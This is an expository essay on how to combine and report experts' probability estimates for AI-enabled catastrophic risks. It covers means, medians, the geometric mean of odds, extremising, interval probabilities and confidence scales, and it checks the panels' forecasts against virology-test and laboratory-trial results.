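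The geometric mean of odds averages the strength of the experts' evidence, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains. Someone who starts at 50% and sees evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen than if it won't should multiply the odds by three. Each further independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, which adds to the log odds. An expert's log odds are therefore the total strength of the evidence that expert has seen. Averaging these totals gives the right answer if all the experts have seen the same evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that averaging is also right in a less obvious case, where two experts have separate evidence but each overstates its strength by a factor of two.

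If experts have separate evidence and report it accurately, any average is too cautious. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and arrive at 25%. Each has evidence of 3 to 1 against the event. Their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against, which gives a probability of 10%, but both means give 25%. Extremising with $\gamma = 2$ gives 10%. A $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 would suit two experts whose evidence partly overlaps.

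For rare events, extremising in this form can go badly wrong, because it treats 50% as everyone's starting point. Suppose the base rate of some attack is 0.01%, and two experts with separate evidence both raise their estimates to 0.1%. Each has multiplied the odds by ten, so the combined probability should be about 1%. The formula with $\gamma = 2$ gives 0.0001%, which is ten thousand times too low. A better formula pushes the result away from the base-rate odds $o_0$:

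$$\ln o = \ln o_0 + \gamma \left( \sum_i w_i \ln o_i - \ln o_0 \right)$$

Neither form of extremising has much justification for AI risk panels. SaferAI's experts read the same briefing, start from the same baseline and hear each other's reasons, so they probably share most of their evidence.

The median makes sense if some answers are likely to be mistakes, like those of the two people who misread the malware question. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. If the expert in the catastrophe panel who said 10% had said 90%, the median would still be 0.3%.

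The numbers alone don't show which assumption holds, so an analyst needs to read the experts' reasons before deciding how much weight to give an extreme answer. In a comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one reader imagines nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is 1 in 100, which is absurdly high. Another commenter replies by asking how likely you are to catch a virus containing a given genetic sequence within a year. Nine people might say 1 in 100 million because the sequence is long, while the tenth says 1 in 10 after looking it up and finding it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The answers are the same as for the lottery, but here the tenth person's is the one to trust.

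### Which kinds of consistency each rule keeps

A pooled probability should not depend on how finely the analyst divides up the alternatives. The mean has this property, which statisticians call *marginalisation*, but logarithmic pooling doesn't. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which one expert assigns 60%, 36% and 4% to three possible outcomes, and another assigns them 75%, 5% and 20%. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%, giving 75%, 15% and 10%. This is sensible, since each expert has nearly ruled out a different alternative. But if the analyst asks only whether the first outcome will happen, the same opinions give 68% instead of 75%. In a survey like Halstead and Righetti's on worms, where participants spread their probability over ranges of yearly damage, logarithmic pooling would make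 the chance of a loss in the lowest range depend on how many ranges the survey offered above it.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this failure as a reason to reject the rule. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that marginalisation can waste information and so isn't a virtue. In its example, Mr. X asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If a professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, that is a good reason to ignore their answer to the first question too. A rule that pools each question separately can't use this information. But an analyst could also remove that professor from the panel and take the mean of the remaining estimates.

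The mean fails a different test, called *external Bayesianity*, which requires the result to be the same whether the experts' estimates are updated on new evidence before or after they are pooled. Suppose two experts say 1% and 20%, and both agree that a new test result is four times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. If the analyst averages the estimates and then updates, the result is 32%. If the experts update first, to 4% and 50%, the average is 27%. The geometric mean of odds gives 17% in either order. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), logarithmic pooling with weights that sum to one is the only rule with this property, provided that the pooled value for each outcome depends only on the outcome itself and the values the experts gave it.

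Changing the weights can stop the mean from depending on the order of averaging and updating. The expert at 20% thought the test result more likely than the expert at 1% did, so the result is evidence in her favour. If the analyst increases her weight accordingly, averaging before or after the update gives 32%. Whether the dependence on order counts against the mean is therefore a matter of whether experts should keep equal weights after one of them has predicted the evidence better.

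*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that no formula satisfies both tests. It also cites the objection that a panel's pooled opinion needn't behave like one person's beliefs. For current AI risk models, marginalisation seems the more useful test to satisfy. Analysts constantly add up probabilities over outcomes and scenarios, but so far they have tended to handle new AI capabilities by looking up another set of answers rather than updating a pooled estimate.

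Extremising does not even preserve a unanimous estimate. If every expert says 10%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 10%, but extremising with $\gamma = 2$ gives 1.2%. The lower figure is right if each expert started at 50% and moved to 10% on separate evidence, but it is hard to defend if they all read the same report.

### Pooling the steps or the totals

When a scenario has several steps, analysts must also choose whether to average the experts' probabilities before or after multiplying across the steps. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives both a probability of 0.9 while another gives both 0.1. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging first gives 0.5 for each step, and multiplying these gives 0.25. With five such steps, the two methods give 0.30 and 0.03, almost a tenfold difference.

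For two steps, the gap between the two results is the covariance of the experts' answers, which measures how far experts who give high answers to one question also give high answers to the other. If one expert had answered 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, both would put the whole attack at 0.09, but averaging the steps first would still give 0.25. Using the geometric mean of odds doesn't remove the gap. In the original example, it gives 0.17 when the experts' totals are pooled and 0.25 when the steps are pooled first, which reverses the direction of the gap.

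In each run of SaferAI's simulation for the ransomware panel, a program picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly damage. The runs together form a *mixture distribution*. Its mean is the average of the nine experts' expected damages, so the method amounts to linear pooling of their total risk estimates. Murray and colleagues chose it because an expert's estimates for different factors tend to be correlated. For example, someone who thinks AI will attract more gangs may also expect more attacks from each gang.

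The effect is large for quantities. If one expert thinks AI will triple the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per attack, expected damage rises 27-fold. If another expects no change, the two totals average to a 14-fold increase. Averaging each factor first gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. Drawing all three factors from one expert preserves the possibility that the first expert is right about all of them. But the program still draws the factors independently within that expert's answers, so it doesn't account for an expert who would raise her estimates of gangs and attempts together on learning that AI was more useful than she thought.

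Murray and colleagues also reject averaging the experts' best guesses, because each guess is the peak of that expert's distribution, and the average of the peaks doesn't correspond to any feature of the combined distribution. Suppose one expert estimates 1 to 20 attacks a month, most likely 3, and another estimates 2 to 8, most likely 4. The average best guess is 3.5, but the mean of the combined distribution is 4.9.

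Logarithmic pooling of whole distributions would multiply the experts' curves instead of mixing them. If two experts' curves for the number of gangs are equally wide on a logarithmic scale but centre on 250 and 1,000, the pooled curve has a single peak around 500. The mixture keeps both peaks, so the disagreement stays visible. SaferAI's curves also have hard upper and lower limits. If one expert's curve ended at 300 gangs and another's started at 400, their product would be zero everywhere, so logarithmic pooling could not produce a combined curve.

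If SaferAI averaged its simulated experts' estimates separately for each factor in the cyber models, the results leave out the effect of one simulated expert giving high or low estimates for every factor. That could explain a small part of the gap between the simulated and human panels.

### How the rules perform on real forecasts

Researchers have compared the rules on questions whose answers are now known. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* cites a 2014 study by Satopää and others, of about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, in which logarithmic pooling did better than linear pooling. Extremising improved the scores further. In a larger set of tournament data, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that the median generally beat the mean, probably because outliers affect it less.

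Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* make a similar point about Metaculus, a public forecasting website. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, the Brier score (average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.138 for the mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.130 for the geometric mean of odds. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the mean's score to 0.122, so weighting mattered about twice as much as the choice of averaging rule. Extremising with $\gamma = 2.5$ didn't improve on the ordinary geometric mean of odds, which suggests that a power that works for one group of forecasters may be too high for another.

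The choice of rule hardly mattered for forecasts from language models. *ForecastBench* (2024) pooled the predictions of its three best models and got Brier scores of 0.194 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.197 for the median. Twice the standard error of each score was more than 0.02, so the gap is too small to show that either rule is better.

Another commenter on the blog post offers an explanation for the success of log odds. He simulated forecasters who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers. Averaging log odds gives extreme answers more influence, and did better than the mean across a wide range of settings. With AI-assisted epidemics, no stream of news is gradually revealing the answer, so an extreme answer is weaker evidence of knowledge, though an expert may still give one because she knows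 more.

These comparisons favour the geometric mean of odds for ordinary forecasting, but they provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. If the invented catastrophe doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is about 0.0005 for a forecast of 2.3% and 0.00001 for one of 0.32%. A slightly better forecast on one ordinary question would outweigh that difference. Logarithmic scores heavily penalise a very low probability if the event happens, but testing a rule with them would require a record that includes some catastrophes.

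*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes how each way of penalising forecasts has a matching pooling rule. The squared penalty matches the mean, and the logarithmic penalty matches the geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pooling). This gives someone who thinks the difference between 0.01% and 1% matters a great deal a reason to prefer logarithmic pooling. Someone calculating expected deaths has a reason to use the mean instead, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability.

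### Pooling forecasts of AI catastrophe

The choice of rule can change published AI forecasts considerably. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for AI experts. With equal weights, the mean of the two is 0.18% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.06%. Saeri and colleagues report a mean of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. If four fifths of their experts had answered 2% and the rest 97%, the mean would still be 21%, but the geometric mean of odds would be 8% and the median 2%.

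Asking for distributions instead of single numbers makes it easier to confuse averaging across experts with averaging over one expert's uncertainty. Suppose one expert thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 20% or 0.1%. Her probability of a catastrophe this year is 10%, because the laws of probability require the ordinary mean here. The geometric mean of odds would give 1.6%, which is wrong. The choice of rule is open to argument only when combining estimates from different experts. Replacing a point estimate of 10% with this distribution therefore doesn't make the catastrophe any less likely. The headline figure falls only if the analyst reports the distribution's median or geometric mean as the risk.

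### Fixing the rule before the answers arrive

An expert who wants to raise the alarm can raise the mean a lot. If the highest answer in the catastrophe panel goes from 10% to 50%, the mean rises from 2.3% to 10.3%, while the geometric mean of odds rises only from 0.32% to 0.5%. An expert who wants to reassure people has more influence on the geometric mean of odds. Changing the lowest answer from 0.01% to one in 100 million reduces the geometric mean from 0.32% to 0.05% and leaves the mean almost unchanged. *Average probabilities, not log odds* treats this as a serious weakness, because one unreliable source can move an average of log odds without limit.

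If one expert answers exactly zero, the pooled odds are zero regardless of the other answers. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which pools forecasts from language models, adopts this as a convention for all its pooling rules, provided that no other forecast is 100%. A panel on catastrophes should instead set a minimum permitted answer, though the choice of minimum also affects the result.

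Honest errors can have the same effect as strategic answers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) considers five runs of a forecasting system, one of which fails and returns 50% by default. If the other four say 95%, the failure lowers the mean by about 9 percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by about 4. The distortion is proportionally much larger for a rare risk. If four experts say 0.1% and a fifth leaves the form at a default of 50%, the mean is 10% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.4%.

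A single expert can't easily move the median far unless the middle answers are far apart, as they were in the malware pilot. But the organisers can move it by inviting more people who share one view.

The median and the geometric mean of odds generally give a lower probability of catastrophe than the mean, which favors a company that wants to release a model over a group campaigning for tighter rules. There are respectable arguments for each rule, so an analyst who chooses one after seeing the experts' answers can change the figure sevenfold without doing anything obviously improper. Before any answers arrive, the analyst should therefore write down the rule, the weights, the lowest permitted answer, the grounds for excluding experts, and the order of pooling and multiplying.

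For expected harm, the best default is probably SaferAI's method, which calculates each expert's total and takes the mean of those totals. It keeps each expert's answers together and gives full weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. Because a single answer can dominate the mean, analysts should also publish the median, the geometric mean of odds, and each expert's anonymised answers.

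## Reporting the result as a distribution, an interval or a range of probabilities

An analyst could use the same expert answers to report expected damage of $226 million a year, a range from $20 million to $180 million, or a 4% chance of more than $1 billion. All three can be correct, but someone deciding whether to release an AI model could easily react to them differently.

### One estimate in six formats

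Suppose a panel's pooled answers about one kind of cyberattack give a distribution for the expected damage in the coming year. It is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve. Half of it lies below $60 million and a quarter above $180 million. The analyst could report the result in any of these ways:

| Format | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Point estimate (mean) | $226 million |
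| Median with quartiles | $60 million ($20 million to $180 million) |
| Full distribution | A curve with 5% below $4 million and 5% above $870 million |
| Probability of exceeding a stated loss | 4% chance that expected damage is above $1 billion |
| Order-of-magnitude band | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Lower and upper probability | Between a 1% and a 15% chance that expected damage is above $1 billion |

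The mean is the right figure to compare with the cost of a safeguard or with a legal limit on expected harm. But a reader who sees only $226 million can't tell whether it comes from thousands of insurance claims or from nine people's guesses.

The median with quartiles shows that the experts are very unsure, but readers can easily mistake the $60 million median for the expected damage, which is almost four times as large. The quartiles also leave out the top quarter of the distribution, which contributes 83% of the mean in this example.

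Readers can calculate the first five figures in the table from the full distribution. But a smooth curve looks as if it is based on more information than the few numbers each expert gave.

The probability that damage exceeds $1 billion suits a regulator who has already chosen that limit. It doesn't show how far above the limit the damage could go, since the probability could be 4% whether the worst cases were $2 billion or $200 billion. The order-of-magnitude band avoids false precision, but it doesn't distinguish $110 million from $900 million.

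The last row can't be derived from the pooled curve. It lists the most sceptical expert's 1% and the most worried expert's 15% separately, so the reader can see how much the answer depends on which expert they believe. But it doesn't give them a single number to use in a calculation.

### Uncertainty about the average year and variation between years

Every row of the table describes *expected* damage, the average over many years under the same conditions. The damage in any one year can be very different. Suppose a type of sabotage happens once every ten years on average and costs $2 billion each time. An analyst who knew both numbers exactly would report expected damage of $200 million a year with no uncertainty. There would be no chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year, even though the chance of losing more than $1 billion next year would be 10%.

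Risk analysts call the first kind of uncertainty *epistemic*, because it comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks as evidence accumulates. The second kind, *aleatory* uncertainty, comes from chance, and more evidence doesn't reduce it.

SaferAI's distributions describe only the first kind of uncertainty. The simulation draws values for the factors but does not simulate individual years, in which more or fewer attacks than average might succeed. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues mention a two-level simulation that would include both kinds. An outer loop would draw the values of the factors, and an inner loop would simulate many possible years with those values. They left out this two-level approach to keep the first version simple.

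For common attacks, this omission probably matters little. If an average of 40 attacks succeed each year, independently of each other, the number will typically vary by about 16% from year to year, which is small compared with the ninefold gap between the quartiles in the table. The variation would be larger if a flaw in widely used software let many attacks succeed at once. But for sabotage of a large power station, or for an epidemic, variation between years is most of what a government has to prepare for.

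The methodology paper is inconsistent about which kind of claim it supports. Its introduction gives the example of being 90% confident that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion, a claim the simulation can support. Its abstract mentions claims about the probability that annual cyber damages exceed a certain amount. Read literally, those claims concern actual losses and would require the second loop. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer such a probability to an expected value.

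### A mean outside the middle half

In SaferAI's chart of the ransomware panel's results, the bar for the mean ends above the line that marks the middle half of the distribution. This can happen without any error, because a long enough upper tail pulls the mean above the upper quartile. In a lognormal distribution, it happens whenever the upper quartile is more than about six times the lower one.

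Multiplying factors can produce such a tail even when no single factor has one. Suppose four independent lognormal factors each have a lower quartile at 0.62 times the median and an upper quartile at 1.60 times. Each factor's mean is then 1.28 times its median, well inside the middle half of its distribution. Their product has its upper quartile at 2.57 times its median and its mean at 2.66 times, just outside the middle half. One or two very worried experts can lengthen the tail further.

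The lines in the chart also leave out part of the uncertainty about uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the risk. Murray and colleagues divide the distribution of risk with AI by the *mean* of the baseline, so the lines include uncertainty about the risk with AI but not about the baseline. A reader who takes a line as the full range for uplift will be overconfident.

The long tail shows only that the experts are unsure about the average loss, and their estimates of that average may leave out extreme losses. Murray and colleagues concede that damage per attack probably has a *fat tail*, meaning that rare catastrophes make up a substantial part of the total, and that people find it hard to allow for such events intuitively.

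Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million and the other costs $200 million. The average is then about $3 million. An expert who thinks of a typical attack might give a best guess of $1 million and a range from $500,000 to $2 million. Even the top of that range is below the average, and running simulations with it will not correct the error. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling such losses separately. An analyst could do this by asking for the typical cost, the chance that an attack becomes a catastrophe, and the cost if it does. In this example, catastrophes add $2 million per attack (1% of $200 million), which is about two thirds of the average.

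### Probability bands

Experts can hardly tell 0.1% from 0.3%, so it may be better to ask them for a probability band than for a number. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) do this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They adapted their framework from a method used in the nuclear and aerospace industries and implemented it as a spreadsheet.

For each scenario, assessors choose a Likelihood Level. Level 8 runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, level 7 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on down to level 1, which ends at 1 in 100 million. Everyday examples help assessors choose. Seven heads in a row belongs in level 7, and being struck by lightning in a given year in level 2. Level 0 is for events that are impossible or less likely than one in a trillion. (Probabilities between one in a trillion and 1 in 100 million have no band, although aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure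 per billion flight hours falls in that gap.)

Assessors also choose one of six Harm Severity Levels, from at least one death or $10 million in damage up to at least 500 million deaths. A table then converts the likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. A 4% chance of $1 billion in damage has likelihood level 7 and severity level 2, which gives risk level 5, the same risk level as a 40% chance of that damage.

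Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands make the estimation manageable and avoid the false precision of exact figures for events without precedent. They also argue that decisions about global catastrophes should rest on the size and plausibility of the harm rather than the precision of the estimate. This is a good reason not to ignore a risk just because nobody can quantify it well, but it doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend. A disaster that would kill 3.5 million people means 3,500 expected deaths if its probability is 1 in 1,000, but 35 if it is 1 in 100,000.

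Each band has a fixed width, so it doesn't record how much the assessor knows. One assessor may have counted thousands of cases and found a rate of 3%, while another may think that anything from 0.01% to 50% is possible and guess 3%. Both enter level 7. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that assuming limited precision for everybody replaces what would otherwise be "grueling assessor-determined uncertainty figures". Assessors must document their evidence and assumptions, so a careful reader can find out which entry was the guess, but more people will read the summary, which shows the same level for both.

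Assessors also lose the width of the bands when they combine steps. If each of five steps is at level 8, the chance of the whole chain could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to certainty. That range covers levels 4 to 8, but assessors have to enter a single level for the scenario. The final risk levels are coarse as well. Several combinations of likelihood and severity give risk level 8, and their expected deaths range from 4,000 to 500,000 even when calculated from the lower limits of their bands.

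When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates, and the framework keeps the highest well-justified one. This is sensible for screening, because overlooking a danger is worse than examining a harmless scenario twice. But the result is closer to an upper bound than a best estimate, and it tends to rise with team size. If assessors' estimates typically scatter by a factor of ten around a common value, the highest of three will be about seven times that value, and the highest of nine about 30 times. Discussion should reduce the scatter, but a report should still state how many people took part.

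Wisakanto and colleagues list error bars as a subject for future research. In a simple version, each assessor would mark the lowest and highest plausible bands. The first assessor above would enter only level 7 and the second would enter levels 5 to 8, so the table would show the difference between them.

### Sets of probabilities

Peter Walley developed this idea into a full theory in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, building on earlier work by Isaac Levi and others. An *imprecise probability* represents a belief by a set $\mathcal{M}$ of probability distributions that the evidence doesn't rule out. Any quantity $X$, such as next year's damage, then has a lower and an upper expectation:

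$$\underline{E}[X] = \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}} E_P[X], \qquad \overline{E}[X] = \max_{P \in \mathcal{M}} E_P[X]$$

If $X$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, these are the event's lower and upper probability.

Walley interprets the bounds as prices for a betting ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The lower probability is the highest price at which you would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which you would sell it. With bounds of 38% and 75%, you would buy at 38 cents or less, sell at 75 cents or more, and do neither in between. In the usual theory of probability, the two prices have to be equal.

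Walley still requires two things of the bounds. The first is that no combination of acceptable bets leads to a certain loss. Someone who gave success a lower probability of 60% and failure a lower probability of 50% would break this rule, because they would pay $1.10 in total for one ticket that pays $1 on success and another that pays $1 on failure. The second, called *coherence*, is that each bound takes account of everything the other bounds imply. For example, the upper probability of success must be one minus the lower probability of failure.

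A set of probabilities, unlike a distribution over them, contains no information about which values are more plausible, so it provides no weights for averaging them. If an analyst instead considers every value between 38% and 75% equally likely, the average is 56.5%, and that is the only number that matters for a single bet.

### The malware pilot as an interval

In Murray and colleagues' malware pilot, the final answers on the hardest task were 38% in group B and 70% to 75% in group A, compared with a baseline of 25%. An analyst who doesn't want to choose between the groups can use the whole range from 38% to 75%.

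Suppose, for example, that 100 attacks a year reach the malware step, that each success causes $1 million of damage, and that a safeguard on the AI model would bring the success rate back to 25%. The safeguard then prevents between $13 million and $50 million of damage a year. It is worth buying at $10 million under every probability in the set, and at $60 million under none of them, so neither decision requires a pooling rule.

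At $30 million, the safeguard pays for itself only if the success rate with AI is above 55%, which lies in the gap between the two groups. Walley's decision rule, *maximality*, rejects an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. Here it rejects neither buying nor refusing. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 rule, *maxmin expected utility*, chooses the option with the best worst-case expected outcome. The highest expected damage is $75 million without the safeguard. With it, the highest expected damage plus the safeguard's cost is $55 million, so buying is the better choice under this rule.

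At the average of the five answers, 58%, buying the safeguard is also the better choice, by $3 million a year. But a decision-maker given only that average wouldn't know that all three members of group A would buy the safeguard and neither member of group B would.

Intervals widen quickly along a chain. The pilot's scenario has three steps with probabilities: getting in, running the malware, and stealing data or money. If experts disagreed as much about the other two steps, multiplying the lower bounds and then the upper bounds would give:

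| Steps | Lower probability | Upper probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 42% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |

If estimates of the number of gangs also range from 250 to 1,000, the ratio for three steps rises from 8 to about 31.

These bounds assume that the most sceptical answer could be right at every step, or the most worried one at every step, but often no expert on the panel gave either set of answers. If one expert answers 38% and 75% for two steps and another answers 75% and 38%, both put the total at 28.5%, but multiplying the bounds gives a range from 14% to 56%. As with pooling, it is better to calculate each expert's total first and then take the lowest and highest, so that the range is wide only if the experts disagree about the total.

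Murray and colleagues considered imprecise probabilities for SaferAI's method. They write that these represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly but can be computationally demanding, and they chose Bayesian networks with ordinary probabilities instead. The computation is indeed difficult for large networks in which steps share causes. But in SaferAI's formula the damage increases when any factor increases, so the bounds can be found with two multiplications, one using all the low values and one using all the high values, or with one calculation per expert.

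### Objections to wide intervals

The most common complaint is that an interval that reflects the experts' full disagreement may be too wide to guide a decision. In the invented catastrophe panel, answers ran from 0.01% to 10%, so a disaster that would kill a million people has an expected toll of between 100 and 100,000 deaths. Maximality would permit almost any policy. The maxmin rule would give a clear answer, but only by adopting the most worried expert's estimate, even if the others had good reasons to disagree.

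Defenders of intervals reply that when the evidence doesn't settle a question, a single number hides this. An interval at least separates the decisions that depend on the disagreement from those that don't, and it shows what research would be worth paying for. At $30 million, an experiment on whether puzzle-solving AI helps with real attacks could settle the decision, but at $10 million it would make no difference. This reply is fair for the malware step but less reassuring for the catastrophe panel, because no affordable experiment would narrow the panel's interval enough.

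Adam Elga raised a deeper problem in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), using two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second does the reverse, so together they earn a certain $5. If the event's probability is given as 38% to 75%, each bet has a positive expectation at some probabilities in that range and a negative one at others, so maximality permits refusing the first and then the second. The usual reply is to evaluate the bets as one plan, which makes refusing both clearly worse than accepting both. For regulators, this is a reason to consider related safeguards together rather than one at a time.

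Another objection is that the bounds are elicited too. If nobody can justify 58%, it is hard to see how anybody could justify 38% rather than 33%, and a sixth participant might have said 20%. Walley answers that an interval may be an incomplete description of someone's beliefs. A cautious analyst can widen it, which settles fewer decisions but doesn't produce wrong ones. The exact bound also matters only near the point where the decision changes. The $10 million safeguard pays for itself above 35%, so the lower bound of 38% leaves a margin of just three percentage points, and reporting that margin is more informative than defending the 38%.

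### Confidence separate from likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, handles a similar problem by using two scales. Under its 2010 guidance, a *likelihood* is a range of probability, such as at least 66% for "likely" and at least 90% for "very likely". *Confidence* runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how much experts agree. Authors generally give a likelihood only for findings in which they have high or very high confidence.

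In the malware pilot, all five participants thought that an AI model able to solve the hardest task would raise the gang's chance of success, but only three thought it would at least double that chance. The evidence for both claims is limited, since nobody had observed such attacks, but agreement is high for the first and low for the second. An author following the IPCC might state the first with medium confidence and the second with low confidence, and would probably give no likelihood for either.

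Two labels are easier to understand than a set of distributions, but assigning a confidence level takes judgement, and no formula links that level to a decision. Readers may also take "low confidence" as a reason to ignore a risk, when it means the risk could be higher or lower than stated.

In 2017, Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed a way to link the two scales. Experts give several nested intervals and hold the wider ones with more confidence. For the malware step, a panel might give 50% to 65% with low confidence, 38% to 75% with medium confidence, and 25% to 90% with high confidence. Decision-makers require more confidence when a mistake would have more serious consequences, so they use a wider interval. Risk panels could collect such answers without much extra work, because SaferAI's experts already state how confident they are in the range they give.

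### What to publish

Readers can convert between most of these formats themselves if they have the underlying answers. A report on elicited risk estimates should therefore include:

- The exact wording of every question, with the time frame, the baseline and the material the experts read. The malware pilot's appendix reproduces all five task descriptions.
- Each expert's answers to all the questions, without names, from before and after discussion. This should include answers the analyst excluded. The pilot's table covers seven people but omits the two who had misread the question, so readers can't check how much their exclusion changed the result.
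- The reasons for each answer. One of the two participants who finally said 38% wrote no reasons for any of the five tasks.
- The pooling rule, when the analyst chose it, and the results under the main alternatives.
- Whether the distribution describes expected harm or the harm in a single year, and how the model treats extreme losses.
- Sensitivity results, including the value of each important factor at which the decision would change. For their nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues calculated how much the distribution of total risk would shift if one of the four main factors became known. They found that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any single factor would leave most of it in place.

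## Checking elicited figures against what happens

An insurer can compare its model of flood risk with the record of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because none has happened, and that the models are meant to help people act before one does. Researchers can still check some of the experts' other predictions, such as how well AI will do on a test or how much it will help beginners in a laboratory. For cyberattacks, they may eventually be able to compare the estimates with actual losses.

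### How little a quiet decade proves

Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, the two medians from the 2025 biorisk study. The probability of ten years without an epidemic is $0.997^{10}$, or 97%, under the first figure and 86% under the second. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore favour the lower figure by 1.13 to 1. Someone who started out thinking both figures equally credible should then be 53% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 250 years without an epidemic.

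An epidemic is five times as likely in any given year under the higher figure, so a single one would favor that figure as strongly as about 130 years without one would favor the lower figure. But investigators would have to establish that people had caused it, and scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. They would also have to find out whether AI had helped.

Forecasts can also change what happens. If governments respond to a high estimate by requiring screening of synthetic DNA, and no epidemic follows, the estimate may have been wrong or the screening may have worked.

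Jackson and colleagues suggest checking the risk models themselves in the meantime. An analyst can vary each input and see how much the result changes, or repeat the study with another panel and see whether the same inputs matter most. These checks are useful for finding fragile results. But if every expert overestimates the number of attackers tenfold, the model will pass both checks and still be wrong by a factor of ten.

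### The forecast for the virology test

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also asked respondents when AI would reach the capabilities in its scenarios. The median respondent thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the condition for the 1.5% estimate, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the study's summary, AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

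The respondents seem to have misjudged what AI could already do, as well as what it would do later. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio describes the size of this gap as a surprise. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. Most respondents probably didn't know that AI had passed the typical specialist before the survey, though beating one typical virologist is easier than matching the best team.

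AI has now met that condition, but 1.5% may not be what the panel would estimate today. An expert who thought the milestone was at least five years away was probably imagining a far more capable AI model than o3. If the test was easier for AI than she thought, passing it is weaker evidence of danger, and she should raise her estimate by less than she had said. However, she has also learned that AI is improving faster than she expected, which is a reason to worry more about 2028. The missed forecast shows that the panel knew too little about what AI could do, but not whether 1.5% is too high or too low.

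### The laboratory trial

In the next check, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to carry out tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models, which again included o3, ran without safety classifiers.

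Participants received no training in laboratory methods and no protocol, so they had to work out what to do and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling two pieces of circular DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

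Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The trial's designers had also made assumptions about success rates to decide how many people to recruit.

| | Internet only | With language models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 |
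| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. This ranking is uncertain because each group was small. None of the institute's tests found a statistically significant difference between groups, although the order stayed the same in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasters.

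The virologists' largest error was overestimating how many beginners would succeed without language models. They expected 30%, more than four times the actual share. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, while the superforecasters' medians imply 8. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, but these suggest that the superforecasters did better mainly because they judged the difficulty of the work more accurately. A risk model also needs an estimate of the uplift from AI.

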